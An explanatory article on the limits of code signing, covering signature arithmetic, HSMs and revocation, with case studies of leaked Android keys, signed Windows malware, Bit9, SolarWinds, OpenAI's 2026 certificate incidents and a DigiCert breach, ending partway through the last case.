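# Trust in signed code when the signing system can be compromised

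## What a valid signature proves

Code signing attaches a digital signature to software so that a computer can check, before running it, which key signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. Operating systems, phones and app stores use this check to decide what to install. Microsoft announced its scheme, Authenticode, with Internet Explorer 3.0 in June 1996, and Linux distributions such as Debian later began signing the package lists they publish, as Kalu and Davis recount in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025).

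The signature check is very hard to cheat if the algorithms are sound, but its scope is narrow. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Signing* warns that Authenticode "cannot guarantee that signed code is safe to run", and attackers exploit the fact that code can be signed without being safe.

### One release, from source to installation

Suppose a company that sells backup software is about to ship version 4.2. Its developers keep their source code in a shared repository. A build system, the machines and scripts that turn source code into the files the company ships, fetches that source along with outside components, compiles everything and produces an installer. Open-source components make up about 80% of the code in a typical codebase, according to a measurement by the software firm Synopsys that Kalu and Davis cite.

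Next, a program computes the installer's hash, a fixed-length number (256 bits under the common SHA-256 standard) that anyone can recompute from the file. Changing a single byte gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the release has many files, the company can sign a single manifest that lists each file and its hash.

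A private key, called the signing key, produces signatures that others accept, and the matching public key lets anyone check those signatures but not make them. Companies usually keep the private key behind a signing service, a machine or program that holds or can use a signing key and signs what callers send it. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency, says the signer should verify who submitted the code and whether that person is authorised to request a signature. Some organisations require two or more people to approve the request.

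A public key doesn't show who owns it, so the user needs a reason to believe it belongs to the company. A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs certificates stating that a public key belongs to a named party. The user's machine holds a short list of trust roots, which are public keys or certificates it accepts without further proof, and the company's certificate has to link back to one of them. Without a CA, the company has to deliver its public key by some other trustworthy route. Downloading the program and the public key from the same website adds little protection, because an intruder on that site can replace both.

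Certificates expire, so to keep old releases installable, the company may send each signature to a timestamp authority, an independent service that adds the time and its own signature. NIST (2008) warned in a draft guideline that a date written in by the signer gives no assurance unless the reader can trust its accuracy.

When the user opens the installer, the machine recomputes the hash, tests the signature against it with the public key, follows the chain of certificates to a trust root, and looks at the dates. It should also look for a revocation, which is an announcement that verifiers should no longer accept a certificate or key. (On Windows the Authenticode signature leaves some parts of the file uncovered, so that publishers can add signatures and timestamps later. It protects the executable code and not every byte.)

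### The arithmetic, and its exact conclusion

In a toy version of RSA, one of the older signature methods, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The signer raises a hash to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. To check the signature, the user's machine cubes it and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Suppose the clean installer hashes to 4. Then 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the signature is 16. The user's machine cubes 16 to get 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. This matches the hash of the file on disk, so the check succeeds.

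(Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the 7 from there. Real RSA keys commonly use a number of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to split.)

A valid signature proves that someone or something able to use the private key applied it to this hash, and that the file has this hash. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) says almost the same, that the verifier gains evidence that nobody has modified the artifact since signing and that the signer controlled the private key at that moment. Official descriptions often claim more. NIST's *Digital Signatures* promises assurance that "the claimed signatory signed the information", and NIST's original US signature standard of 1994 says that only the possessor of a private key can generate signatures with it. Neither statement follows from the arithmetic, because a process on the company's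 network can trigger a signature without possessing the key, and the claimed signatory may know nothing about it.

Even this narrow conclusion is useful. A plain checksum lets a user confirm that a file matches a published number, but not who published the number. Package registries (central sites where programmers download components) can enforce logins and keep audit logs, but Kalu and Davis argue that those controls don't protect a file after it leaves the registry. They count two parties, including the user, when a producer hands over software directly, three when a registry sits in between, and four when a mirror or company cache serves the copy. Files carried into an isolated network on removable media are even further from the registry's protections. A signature travels with the file through all of these steps. But their argument concerns tampering after the producer has signed, and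 an attacker who gets in before then gets the same protection for a malicious file.

### The premises between "signed" and "safe"

Suppose an attacker has a version of the installer that also copies customers' passwords, and that it hashes to 9. Putting this version on the download site with the old signature, 16, fails because the user's machine still gets 4 when it cubes the signature, rather than 9. The attacker needs the signature 15, because 15³ is 3,375, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by the modulus. An attacker can get this signature, or an equivalent one under another key, in several ways, each corresponding to one of the user's assumptions.

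1. The source was honest. If a developer, or the author of one of the outside components, has written the password thief into the source, the build system compiles it faithfully, the hash comes out as 9 and the signing service returns 15.
2. The build was faithful. Here reviewers have read the source and it is clean, but an intruder on the build machine inserts the extra code during compilation. The signing service receives 9 and returns 15.
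3. The signer saw what they were signing. The release manager tests the clean installer and approves it. Malware on the manager's workstation shows 4 on the screen and submits 9.
4. Only authorised people could use the key. An intruder who has copied the 7, or who has a working login to the signing service, makes the 15 directly.
5. The issuer named the right party. The attacker generates a fresh pair of keys and deceives or breaks into a CA to get a certificate in the company's name. The signature is now some number other than 15, but it fits the attacker's public key, and the certificate leads back to a genuine trust root.
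6. The verifier's trust root is sound. The attacker slips a root certificate of their own into the list on the user's machine and can then issue certificates in anyone's name.

If any one of the six premises fails, a valid signature is not enough reason to trust the code. The user's machine does the same calculation on the same numbers whichever of the first four fails, so an investigator cannot tell from the signature which one it was.

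Cooper and colleagues list many of the same threats: theft of the private key, wrongly issued certificates, misplaced trust in certificates or keys, and the signing of malicious code by mistake, by an insider or after an intrusion. They add weak cryptography, which would undermine the calculation itself. There is less guidance on whether the source can be trusted. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification, distinguishes source integrity (the source reflects what its producer intended) from build integrity (the package came from that source, unmodified). A producer who intends harm satisfies both, and SLSA offers no solution when that producer's software is closed-source.

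"Safe" here means only "what an honest company meant to ship". Version 4.2 may have an ordinary security hole, and so may version 3.9. The older version's signature could still pass, and an attacker can give users that release as if it were an update. Cooper and colleagues therefore recommend signing the version number along with the code and having the verifier refuse anything older than what is already installed.

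### The vocabulary of the defences

Most defences support one or two of these premises. To control the key, companies buy a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a private key internally and is designed not to release it. Some go further and air-gap the signing machine, so that it has no network connection to other systems. They may also require a quorum, the minimum number of people or devices (k out of n) that must approve a signature. A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed procedure for creating or using an important key.

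A reproducible build produces identical bytes from the same source, tools and instructions, so a second party can check a build by repeating it and comparing hashes. A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source, builder and steps produced a file. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement about the code it is running, which can supply evidence of what a build machine ran. A transparency log is a public append-only record of signatures or certificates that others can monitor, which gives a company some chance of noticing a certificate in its name that it never requested.

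Signing and verification work on any file, not only programs. SLSA's definition of an artifact covers any fixed blob of data, and AI developers can sign a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights and training state at one point in training) just as they would sign an installer.

### Stealing a key and using it in place

Cooper and colleagues say that a signing system must protect its private keys from "extraction or unauthorized use". Extraction and unauthorized use are different attacks with different consequences.

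A thief who extracts the key can sign code on their own computer until verifiers stop accepting the key. The company's records may show that the key was copied, but they won't show what the thief signed. An intruder can also use the key without copying it, by sending requests to the signing service from a machine or account that the service already accepts. Each malicious signature is then made on the company's own equipment, so the company can end the attack by cutting off the intruder's access. If it has a log that the intruder could not edit, it can also list the hashes the intruder had signed.

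Revocation also depends on whether an intruder stole the key or used it in place. If the company knows when the key was stolen and its releases carry trustworthy timestamps, verifiers can keep accepting everything it signed before that date. An intruder who used the key in place may have got a malicious file signed on a Tuesday, between genuine releases on Monday and Wednesday under the same certificate, so no cutoff date would reject that file and keep both releases.

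Preventing an attacker from extracting a key from an HSM does not by itself prevent them from using it there, because the HSM signs any hash that an accepted caller submits. An intruder on the build machine needs neither the key nor a login to the signing service. They can alter the installer and wait for the company to sign it on release day. This is arguably not misuse of the key, since an authorised service acted on an authorised request, but storing the key securely does not prevent it either.

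In a newer approach that Kalu and colleagues call identity-based signing, a developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and a CA issues a short-lived certificate for a new key pair. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who can log in as the developer, or run code inside an automated job that logs in as the developer, can obtain a valid certificate for as long as the access lasts.

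### How a compromised host spreads

Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli (2025), in *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs*, turned this kind of reasoning into rules that a computer can apply. They extended MulVal, an open-source tool that takes a description of a network and its known weaknesses and derives the paths an intruder could follow. Each rule has the form "if these facts hold, so does this one", and the conclusion of one rule can set off the next. In plain words, the rules that bear on signed code are these:

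| If | and | then |
|---|---|---|
| a host is compromised | a private key was present on it | the key is compromised |
| a key is compromised | that key signed a certificate | the certificate is compromised |
| a certificate is compromised | verifiers use it to validate an artifact | the artifact is malicious |
| a host is compromised | it hosts a build environment | the build environment is compromised |
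| a build environment is compromised | it ran a build step | the build step is compromised |
| a build step is compromised | it generated an artifact | the artifact is malicious |
| an artifact is malicious | it runs on a host | that host is compromised |

Under the last rule, a malicious artifact compromises the machines that run it. If one of those machines belongs to another software maker, the rules apply again from there, as happened in the 2023 attack on the phone-software company 3CX. A CA's key matters much more than a single company's because, under the second rule, compromising it also compromises every certificate it has signed.

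These rules lean toward assuming compromise. A key counts as compromised if it was present on a compromised host, whether or not the intruder found it, and Soeiro and colleagues then treat every artifact that the key signed as malicious. The printed rules don't account for time, so even a release signed years before the break-in counts as malicious. They also have no separate term for using a key without extracting it. An analyst modelling an HSM therefore has to decide whether the key inside it was "present" on the host that calls it. Counting it as present overstates the theft, but leaving it out hides the fact that an intruder on that host can still request signatures. The rules seem tolerable for deciding what to investigate first, but they would greatly overestimate the damage in many cases.

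In one worked scenario, an attack reaches the output of a build without touching a signing key. The attacker gets into a web server through a flaw in its Apache software, then takes full control through a second flaw, in a component called polkit. The server passes a software artifact to another host, which runs builds. The rules mark the artifact as malicious, then the build host, the build environment, the build step and finally the two files that the step generates.

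If the backup company builds and signs on one machine, both the key rules and the build rules in the table apply after a single break-in. If it moves the key to a separate host that the intruder cannot reach, only the build rules apply. The intruder can still use the build machine to produce a malicious installer, which the uncompromised signing host then signs.

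## How attackers have obtained valid signatures

### Keys that developers published by accident

Some developers unknowingly publish their signing keys. An Android developer usually keeps the private key in a password-protected file called a keystore, and the project's build settings contain the file's location and password. A developer who uploads the whole project to a public site such as GitHub may give strangers everything they need to sign code as that developer.

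Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection*, measured how often this happens. Every month from April 2023 to August 2024, they searched GitHub for Android projects whose build settings mentioned signing, downloaded them, and kept each keystore containing a private key that could sign apps. They did not crack any passwords, and counted a keystore as compromised only if its password was in the build settings as plain text or in a public file that the settings pointed to. This leaves out keys on other hosting sites, in other file formats, or protected only by weak passwords, so the true number is presumably higher.

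In one study, researchers collected 56,510 keystore files, 82.5% of which came with a plain-text password. Removing duplicates left 5,673 compromised keystores, which contained 6,602 signing keys. (The paper's introduction gives 5,673 as the number of keys, but the results section shows that it is the number of keystores.) The most common passwords were "android", "password" and "123456".

A leaked key does little harm unless people install software signed with it, so Meng and colleagues compared the leaked certificates with those in 4,196 apps. They took the apps from the popularity rankings of Google Play and Wandoujia, a Chinese app store, and from the software preinstalled on 11 devices. They found matches for 278 apps. Of these, 26 were in public app stores, including Baidu's map app and the travel app Ctrip, and were signed with nine different keys.

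The other 252 came preinstalled, and most of the keys behind them were public test keys rather than leaked ones. Google publishes these test keys with Android's source code and warns manufacturers never to use them in a released product. Meng and colleagues trace 12 of the 13 exposed keys on preinstalled apps to that set. They also say that the exposed keys affect over 10 billion users, which is more than the world's population. Their estimates are based on app stores' download counts, which can include the same person many times.

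To test whether an exposed key would work in an attack, Meng and colleagues took Baidu's keyboard app, added code that records what the user types, raised the version number and signed the result with the exposed key. Android accepts an update only if the same key signed the old version and the new one, and their test phone installed the fake update over the genuine app. A real attacker would still need a way to deliver the fake. Google Play has protections against this, but many Android users get their apps from other stores or from websites. Meng and colleagues don't report that any criminal has used the keys they found.

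One keystore was named "carlife.keystore". CarLife is Baidu's system for linking a phone to a car's head unit, the computer and screen in the dashboard, and it runs on more than 1,100 vehicle models from 99 manufacturers in the Chinese market. None of the apps already collected matched this key, so the researchers downloaded the CarLife+ phone app from Baidu's website, and its certificate matched. They argue that a fake CarLife app could spy on the driver, cover the dashboard screen with advertisements, or turn it black, but they did not carry out this attack. The app they matched runs on the phone, so the 1,100 figure measures how widely carmakers use CarLife, not how many dashboards would accept code signed with this key.

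Replacing a leaked Android key is slow, because phones check every future update for the old key, and Google recommends that signing keys stay valid for at least 25 years. Meng and colleagues warned the developers of the 26 store apps, but only one developer had finished changing keys when they wrote their paper. The GitHub projects were no longer public by then, but other people may have made copies.

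### Stolen keys and deceived issuers on Windows

Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, in *Certified Malware* (2017), started from malware that carried a signature and tried to work out how its makers had got it, whereas Meng and colleagues started from keys and looked for software. The malware dates from 2003 to about 2014, before CAs adopted stricter rules for issuing code-signing certificates, but the ways of getting a signature are much the same today.

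Kim and colleagues started with antivirus data that Symantec had gathered from 10.9 million computers. About a million of the files that Symantec's products had flagged had signatures. Kim and colleagues removed adware and similar unwanted programs, because their publishers often sign them under their own names with certificates they obtained honestly. They then kept only files that at least 20 antivirus products flagged as malicious. This left 325 samples, of which 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 different certificates. Because the threshold is so strict, the count of 189 is a poor measure of how common signed malware was. Lowering the threshold to five products raised the number of malware samples to 1,136.

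The researchers couldn't observe thefts directly, so they looked at what else each certificate had signed. If a certificate had signed both ordinary software and malware, they inferred that it belonged to an honest company and that someone else had gained access to the key, since a fraudster with their own certificate has little reason to sign harmless programs. If a certificate had signed only malware, they searched business directories for the company named on it. If the company existed at the stated address, they concluded that someone had impersonated it to a CA. Otherwise, they suspected a shell company. They also checked each case by hand.

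| How the attacker got the signature | Certificates | Share that CAs revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised an honest publisher's key | 72 | 15.3% |
| Infected a developer's machine, so that the developer signed malicious code | 3 | not given |
| Impersonated a real company to a CA | 22 | 40.9% |
| Used a shell company | 5 | 80.0% |
| Unclassified | 9 | not given |

The 72 compromised keys are the largest group, but the method cannot distinguish keys that were copied from keys that an intruder used without copying them. In both cases, legitimate and malicious software are signed with the same certificate. Kim and colleagues emailed 23 publishers and got eight replies. All confirmed that the certificates were theirs, and five had not known about the abuse. One said a thief might have taken the key from machines that every developer in the company could use. Two insisted that the antivirus products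 were wrong, but Kim and colleagues rechecked the files and disagreed.

The 27 certificates in the impersonation and shell-company rows violate a different assumption, that the issuer named the right party. One of them named a Korean delivery company. A business like this is a good one to impersonate because it has no software of its own and no reason to watch for certificates in its name.

In the three developer-machine cases, the malware was Induc, which infected files used by the compiler for the Delphi programming language. Every program the developer then compiled contained a copy of Induc, and the developer signed and shipped those programs. Kim and colleagues found 180 developer machines among 93,016 infected computers, and took this as a sign of how far an infection can spread through software people have reason to trust.

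Of the abused certificates, CAs revoked the compromised ones least often. Across all kinds, Kim and colleagues found seven certificates where the CA had set the revocation date after the malware's timestamp, so the malware's signature stayed valid. When the CA revoked a certificate used for Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, it set the date to when the attackers had signed the malware, which also invalidated genuine programs the publisher had signed later. Kim and colleagues estimated that about 80% of all the abused certificates remained unrevoked more than five and a half years after their first malicious use.

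Some attackers used invalid signatures, which can work if the software on the user's machine doesn't verify them. In 101 of the samples, someone had copied the signature from another program, so it didn't match the file's hash. Kim and colleagues tested this method by copying each of two old signatures onto five pieces of ransomware, which gave them ten test files. Thirty-four antivirus products that had detected the originals missed at least one of the altered files, and three products missed eight of the ten. Windows treated the files as unsigned and warned about them in most situations, but it let the user run them anyway.

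### Bit9: signing malware on the company's own machine

Bit9, a security company, sold software that let a customer's computers run only approved programs. The journalist Brian Krebs, who broke the story of a breach at Bit9 on his news site, KrebsOnSecurity (2013), explained that the software trusted Bit9 by default, so a protected machine would run anything Bit9 had signed. This made the company's signing key an obvious target for an attacker who wanted to get into its customers' computers.

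The Bit9 attackers broke into a public web server in July 2012 by SQL injection (typing database commands into a website that fails to filter them out). SecurityWeek's *Malware Attack Linked to Bit9 Hack, Researchers Say* quotes a blog post by Bit9's chief technology officer, Harry Sverdlove, that describes the rest of the route. The attackers installed a backdoor and took over at least two legitimate user accounts, which they used to reach a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on shared hardware) that held one of Bit9's code-signing certificates and its key. They downloaded malicious files, signed them with Bit9's certificate, and took the signed files away. Sverdlove counted 32 signed files.

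According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Malware Found Matches Code Used Vs. Defense Contractors in 2012* (2013), Bit9 hadn't actively signed anything with that certificate since January 2012, but it was valid until May 2013. In July 2012, an employee started up the old virtual machine that contained it. The machine went offline again from August to December and came back in early January 2013. Bit9 learned of the breach from an outside party on 29 January, 200 days after 13 July 2012, the earliest date that Krebs found on a malicious signature.

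Sverdlove's description fits use of the key in place better than theft, because the attackers brought their files to the key and signed them there. Krebs nonetheless called this a theft of the certificate, as do most later accounts. Symantec's *Hidden Lynx*, a report on the group it holds responsible, also describes attackers who got into Bit9's signing infrastructure and "used this system to sign a number of malware files". The dates fit use in place too, since both signed files that Krebs traced were dated July 2012, while the virtual machine was running, and a thief with a copy of the key could have kept signing through the autumn. But two files are a small sample, and none of these accounts rules out that the attackers also took a copy.

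(The published accounts disagree about when the signing happened. Dunn (2014), in *The Scary and Terrible Code Signing Problem You Don't Know You Have*, places it after the machine came back in January 2013 and says that nobody had identified malware signed before that. Krebs's two files contradict this, and he found them by matching hashes that Bit9 itself had given to antivirus companies, so his dates seem the better evidence.)

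The attackers used the signed files against three of Bit9's customers, which the company declined to name. They served the malware from websites that they had already broken into and that people at those organisations were likely to visit. "This wasn't a campaign against us, it was a campaign using us," Sverdlove told Krebs. He said the attackers had come after Bit9 because they couldn't get at its customers directly. This is plausible, but Bit9 sells a protection product and had an interest in believing it. Krebs reported no evidence of earlier failed attacks on those customers.

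Unauthorised people were able to use Bit9's signing key, and Bit9 had made this easy. The company admitted that it had not installed its own product on "a handful of computers", SecurityWeek reported, although it advised customers to install it on every machine. Bit9's statement said that the intruders had gained "temporary access" to the certificate. The length of access can matter, although SecurityWeek objected that it made no difference. If the intruders used the key without copying it, shutting down the virtual machine stopped them from signing more files, but it did not affect the files they had already signed. Bit9 could call the access temporary only if it was sure that nobody had copied the key.

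Adobe had a similar breach around the same time. In Dunn's summary, attackers got into the company's network, reached a build server, and used it to request signatures for two malicious utilities.

### SolarWinds: changing the source for the length of a build

Attackers put a backdoor into SolarWinds' software without needing access to a signing key. In December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed, in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, that the backdoor, which it named SUNBURST, was in official updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that organisations use to monitor their networks. FireEye later attributed the campaign to APT29, a group that the US and British governments link to Russian intelligence.

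CrowdStrike, one of the firms that helped SolarWinds investigate, studied a build server and found the program that had done the work. Its report, CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* (2021), describes how the program operated:

1. SUNSPOT started whenever the build server booted. Every second it looked for a running copy of MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft tool that manages compilation.
2. When it found one, it read the tool's memory to learn which project the server was building. If it wasn't Orion, SUNSPOT left it alone.
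3. If it was Orion, SUNSPOT computed the hash of one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and went on only if the file was exactly the version that the attackers had prepared for. Inserting a replacement that didn't fit the rest of the code might have broken the build, and the developers would have investigated.
4. It saved a copy of the original file and put the attackers' version in its place, under the same name, before the compiler read it.
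5. When the build ended, it put the original back and deleted the copy.

The attackers placed their code between instructions that turn some compiler warnings off and on again, so that warnings about the extra lines wouldn't appear in the build records. They also seem to have given themselves a way to stop SUNSPOT safely, because killing it while it was running could have left the source half-changed and caused a build to fail.

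A developer who opened InventoryManager.cs before or after the build would have seen clean code. None of the steps that CrowdStrike lists writes to the company's shared source repository or involves a signing key or signing tool. SolarWinds controlled its key, but the build produced software that did not match the source, so any signature that the company applied afterward would also cover the backdoor. In the XZ Utils case of 2024, by contrast, a trusted maintainer of the open-source project planted the backdoor.

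CrowdStrike ran the malicious program in a test environment, so there is little doubt about what it did. It is less clear how the attackers prepared. The copy that CrowdStrike analysed carries a build date of 20 February 2020, and CrowdStrike infers that its makers already understood how SolarWinds built Orion. According to TechTarget's *The SolarWinds attacks*, SolarWinds said in May 2021 that the intruders had been in its development environment and internal systems for nine months before they made a test run, which gave them time to learn this. SolarWinds estimated at that point that the attackers had gone on to breach fewer than 100 of its customers.

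### OpenAI: a signing job that downloaded malware

OpenAI exposed a signing key during routine work, whereas Bit9's was on a forgotten machine. OpenAI signs its macOS apps with the help of a workflow on GitHub Actions, a service that runs build scripts automatically. The workflow downloads some of its tools from the internet, and on 31 March 2026 one of those tools was malicious.

The tool was Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. As The Hacker News (2026) reported, attackers had taken over the account of an Axios maintainer on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and published two poisoned versions that installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux. Google's threat researchers attributed the attack to a North Korean group. OpenAI's workflow downloaded and ran one of the two versions, 1.14.1, while it had access to the signing certificate for the ChatGPT desktop app, Codex,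 the Codex command-line tool and the Atlas browser. (OpenAI writes "certificate" for the certificate together with its private key.)

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) gives the root cause as two mistakes in the workflow's settings. The workflow referred to an outside component by a floating tag, a label that the component's owner can move to new code at any time, so the code OpenAI ran could change without any action by OpenAI. A commit hash would have tied the workflow to one exact version. The workflow also set no minimum age for new packages, a setting that makes the package manager ignore a version until it has been public for some time, so that others have a chance to discover if it is malicious.

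The evidence shows only that the malware ran in a job that could use the key. OpenAI concluded that the malware had "likely not" copied the certificate, based on when it ran, when the job received the certificate, and the order of the job's steps. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm but did not publish the firm's findings with the post. It also checked that nobody had altered its published apps, which matters because malicious code in a signing job could in principle change the app as well as steal the key.

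OpenAI also checked Apple's notarization records. Notarization is an automated security check to which developers submit finished macOS apps, and by default macOS blocks downloaded apps that haven't passed it. OpenAI recognised every notarization under the old certificate, which is good evidence that no attacker had a fake OpenAI app notarized. It is weaker evidence that no attacker had the key, because the records would not show a thief who was keeping the key for later or who had signed something without submitting it to Apple.

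### OpenAI: signing keys in internal repositories

Six weeks later, OpenAI had to do much of this again. In May 2026, an attack known as Mini Shai-Hulud spread through poisoned npm packages, including packages from TanStack, a popular open-source project, that carried valid provenance attestations. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), it then accessed some of the internal source code repositories those employees could read and searched for passwords and keys.

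This time OpenAI confirmed a theft. It says the attackers took only "limited credential material" from the repositories. The same repositories contained signing certificates for its iOS, macOS and Windows products, and its post also lists Android among the affected signing keys. OpenAI doesn't say whether the stolen material included any signing key. It reports no misuse of the stolen credentials and no malicious software signed in its name.

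This is the same problem that Meng and colleagues found on GitHub, but in a private repository. Keeping a signing key in a repository is convenient because the build scripts are there too, but everyone who can read the repository can copy the key, and so can any malware on their laptops. After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun installing stricter package settings across the company, including a minimum release age, but the two devices had not yet received them. OpenAI says the settings would have prevented the download.

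### Why OpenAI replaced the certificates anyway

OpenAI replaced its signing certificates after both incidents, though it had not established that anyone had stolen a signing key. The company cannot see what a thief signs with a copied key, and an investigation can find evidence of a theft but can rarely rule one out. If OpenAI had kept the old macOS certificate and the key had been stolen, somebody could have distributed malware that passed the signature check on any Mac as ChatGPT. OpenAI chose the predictable trouble of replacing the certificate over that risk.

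After both incidents, OpenAI delayed revoking the old certificate to give users time to update. Revocation makes macOS block new downloads and first launches of every app signed with that certificate, including genuine ones. The first incident was on 31 March, and OpenAI announced it on 10 April and scheduled full revocation for 8 May. After the TanStack attack, it announced on 13 May that it would revoke on 12 June. In the meantime, it worked with Apple to stop new notarization under the old certificate. A fake app signed with a stolen key would then fail Apple's check, and macOS would block it unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. OpenAI said it would revoke sooner if it saw any misuse.

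This delay seems reasonable only because Apple checks apps separately from the developer's signature. If users' machines checked only the signature and the revocation list, a company would have had to choose between breaking its own software immediately and leaving a possibly stolen key valid for a month.

The change caused some trouble despite the delay. Some businesses restrict which apps their Macs may run, and OpenAI told them on its help page to update any rule that checked the certificate's fingerprint. Rules based on OpenAI's Apple developer identifier did not need to change. In a thread on Apple's developer forum titled *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a user complained of waking up to find Codex in the bin and suspected a dispute between the two companies. An Apple support engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's post about Axios.

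OpenAI had introduced the new macOS certificate by 10 April. On 13 May, five days after the date set for revoking the old one, it announced that it was replacing the new one too.

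## The case for locking keys in hardware

OpenAI replaced its signing certificates in 2026 without knowing whether anyone had copied the keys. A hardware security module (HSM) is meant to remove that doubt. If the key has never left the device, an intruder can sign only until the company cuts off their access, and the company doesn't have to replace the certificate for fear that someone has a copy of the key.

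Hardware also prevents accidents like the leaked keystores on GitHub, because a key inside an HSM has no file for a developer to upload.

The CA that issues the company's certificate has to protect its own, more powerful keys at least as well. CAs therefore keep their keys in HSMs, create them in scripted ceremonies and undergo regular audits. The makers of browsers and operating systems can stop trusting a CA that falls short, which may put it out of business. Together these measures make a strong case because they protect both the publisher's key and the CA's.

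### What the device does

Many HSMs take commands through a standard interface called PKCS #11. When a program requests a new key pair, the device draws a random number from its own hardware, computes the public key and returns it with a handle, which the program uses to refer to the private key in later commands. The program can then send a hash and the handle, and the device returns a signature. With the toy RSA key from earlier, the program would receive the modulus 33 and the public exponent 3, but the private exponent 7 would stay in the device.

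Two settings control whether a key can leave the device. If a key is "sensitive", the device won't reveal its value in readable form. If it is also not "extractable", the device won't release it in encrypted form either. The device records whether it generated the key and whether the key has ever been extractable, so nobody can import a key that has copies elsewhere, make it non-extractable and pass it off as one that never left the device. Some HSMs can also sign a statement about these settings with a key that the manufacturer installed, and a CA can check that statement before it issues a certificate.

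HSMs can break or burn, so most owners want a backup of the signing key. Usually the device wraps the key, which means encrypting it under another key, the wrapping key, and releases only the encrypted result. A second HSM that holds the same wrapping key can unwrap it. This weakens the protection against copying, because anyone who controls the wrapping key can copy the signing key, so owners often split the wrapping key among several people. They also have to avoid letting a program both wrap keys and decrypt ordinary data with the same wrapping key. Such a program could wrap the signing key, ask the device to decrypt the result as if it were data, and read the key.

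The owner then sets an access policy for who may use each key and for what. A company might let only its release server request signatures, and only during one hour each month. An intruder who controls that server would then have 12 hours a year to request extra signatures instead of 8,760.

Logs show what happened while an intruder had access to the signing system. If the company published 14 files in a month and the log contains 15 hashes, the company should find out what the extra one was. To make this comparison, it needs a log that the intruder can't edit and a record of what it meant to sign.

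### What the industry requires

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities (CAs) and software companies, writes the rules for publicly trusted code-signing certificates. Under its Baseline Requirements for code signing, publishers have had to generate and keep the private keys for new certificates in certified hardware since 1 June 2023. The hardware must meet at least Level 2 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic devices, or an equivalent international rating. A publisher can own the device, rent one from a cloud provider or use a signing service that has one. The CA has to check that the key is kept in such hardware, for example by sending the publisher a device with the key already inside or by accepting an auditor's report.

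Certificates issued since 1 March 2026 can last at most 460 days, whereas the previous limit was 39 months.

The rules apply to the code-signing certificates that Windows accepts from commercial CAs. Apple issues its own developer certificates, and Android developers sign with keys that no CA has certified. The rules therefore did not cover OpenAI's macOS key or the keys that Meng and colleagues found on GitHub.

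In Kim and colleagues' older Windows data, 72 of 111 certificates had compromised keys. That is an upper limit on the number of cases hardware storage could have prevented, because it would have stopped only attackers who copied a key. It would not have prevented the 27 cases in which certificates went to impostors and shell companies, since someone who can deceive a CA can also buy an approved device.

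### The device signs what it receives

An HSM can't distinguish the hash of a clean installer from that of a malicious one, so its protection depends on the programs and people allowed to call it. The SolarWinds attackers changed the software before the company signed it, so an HSM would have signed the altered version. The Bit9 attackers could have used an HSM to sign their 32 files if the virtual machine they controlled had been allowed to call it.

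A developer's USB signing device has the same weakness. If the developer leaves it plugged in and unlocked, malware on the computer can request signatures. Some devices require a touch or a PIN for each signature, which limits how many an intruder can get unnoticed. But malware can still wait for a genuine signing request and replace the hash with its own.

Even after the company cuts off the intruder, it has to make other people's computers reject the files the intruder already signed.

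### Choosing a revocation date

Suppose the backup-software company discovers on 20 April 2026 that an intruder used its HSM to sign malware on 10 March. The company has signed three genuine releases under the same certificate, and every signature has a trustworthy timestamp. The CA must choose the revocation date, which Windows can treat as a cutoff.

| Signed in 2026 | File | If the revocation date is 20 April | If the revocation date is 10 March |
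|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Version 4.2 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 10 March | Malware | Accepted | Rejected |
| 24 March | Version 4.3 | Accepted | Rejected |
| 14 April | Version 4.4 | Accepted | Rejected |

The earlier revocation date stops the malware but also breaks two legitimate releases, while the later one spares the company's customers that disruption but leaves the malware with a valid signature. Certificate authorities made both choices in the cases that Kim and colleagues described.

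The cutoff works only because the attacker can't get an honest timestamp authority to issue an earlier date. If the attacker omits the timestamp, Windows can't verify that the signature was made before the cutoff and should reject it once it receives the revocation.

The company can reduce the damage by signing versions 4.3 and 4.4 again under a new certificate and giving customers time to install them before the CA revokes the old one, although the malware's signature stays valid in the meantime. Certificates with shorter lifetimes also help, because each covers fewer releases that an early revocation date could break. A company that releases software monthly would sign about 39 releases under a 39-month certificate but only about 15 under a 460-day one. If every release had its own certificate, the CA could revoke the one used for the malware and break at most one genuine version.

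An HSM log contains the hash of the malicious file, so antivirus companies can also block that file while the certificate stays valid. They need to match the hash that Authenticode signs, because an attacker can change the file's ordinary hash without breaking the signature. Blocking the file protects only computers that receive the blocklist.

### DigiCert: certificates delivered to an attacker

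In April 2026 an attacker obtained code-signing certificates meant for customers of DigiCert, a global CA, without breaking into the customers' hardware. According to DigiCert's incident report, quoted by The Hacker News, someone contacted its support team by chat on 2 April and sent a ZIP file disguised as a customer's screenshot. The ZIP file contained a malicious Windows screensaver, which runs as a program. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* reports that DigiCert blocked several delivery attempts, but the attacker took over two support computers.

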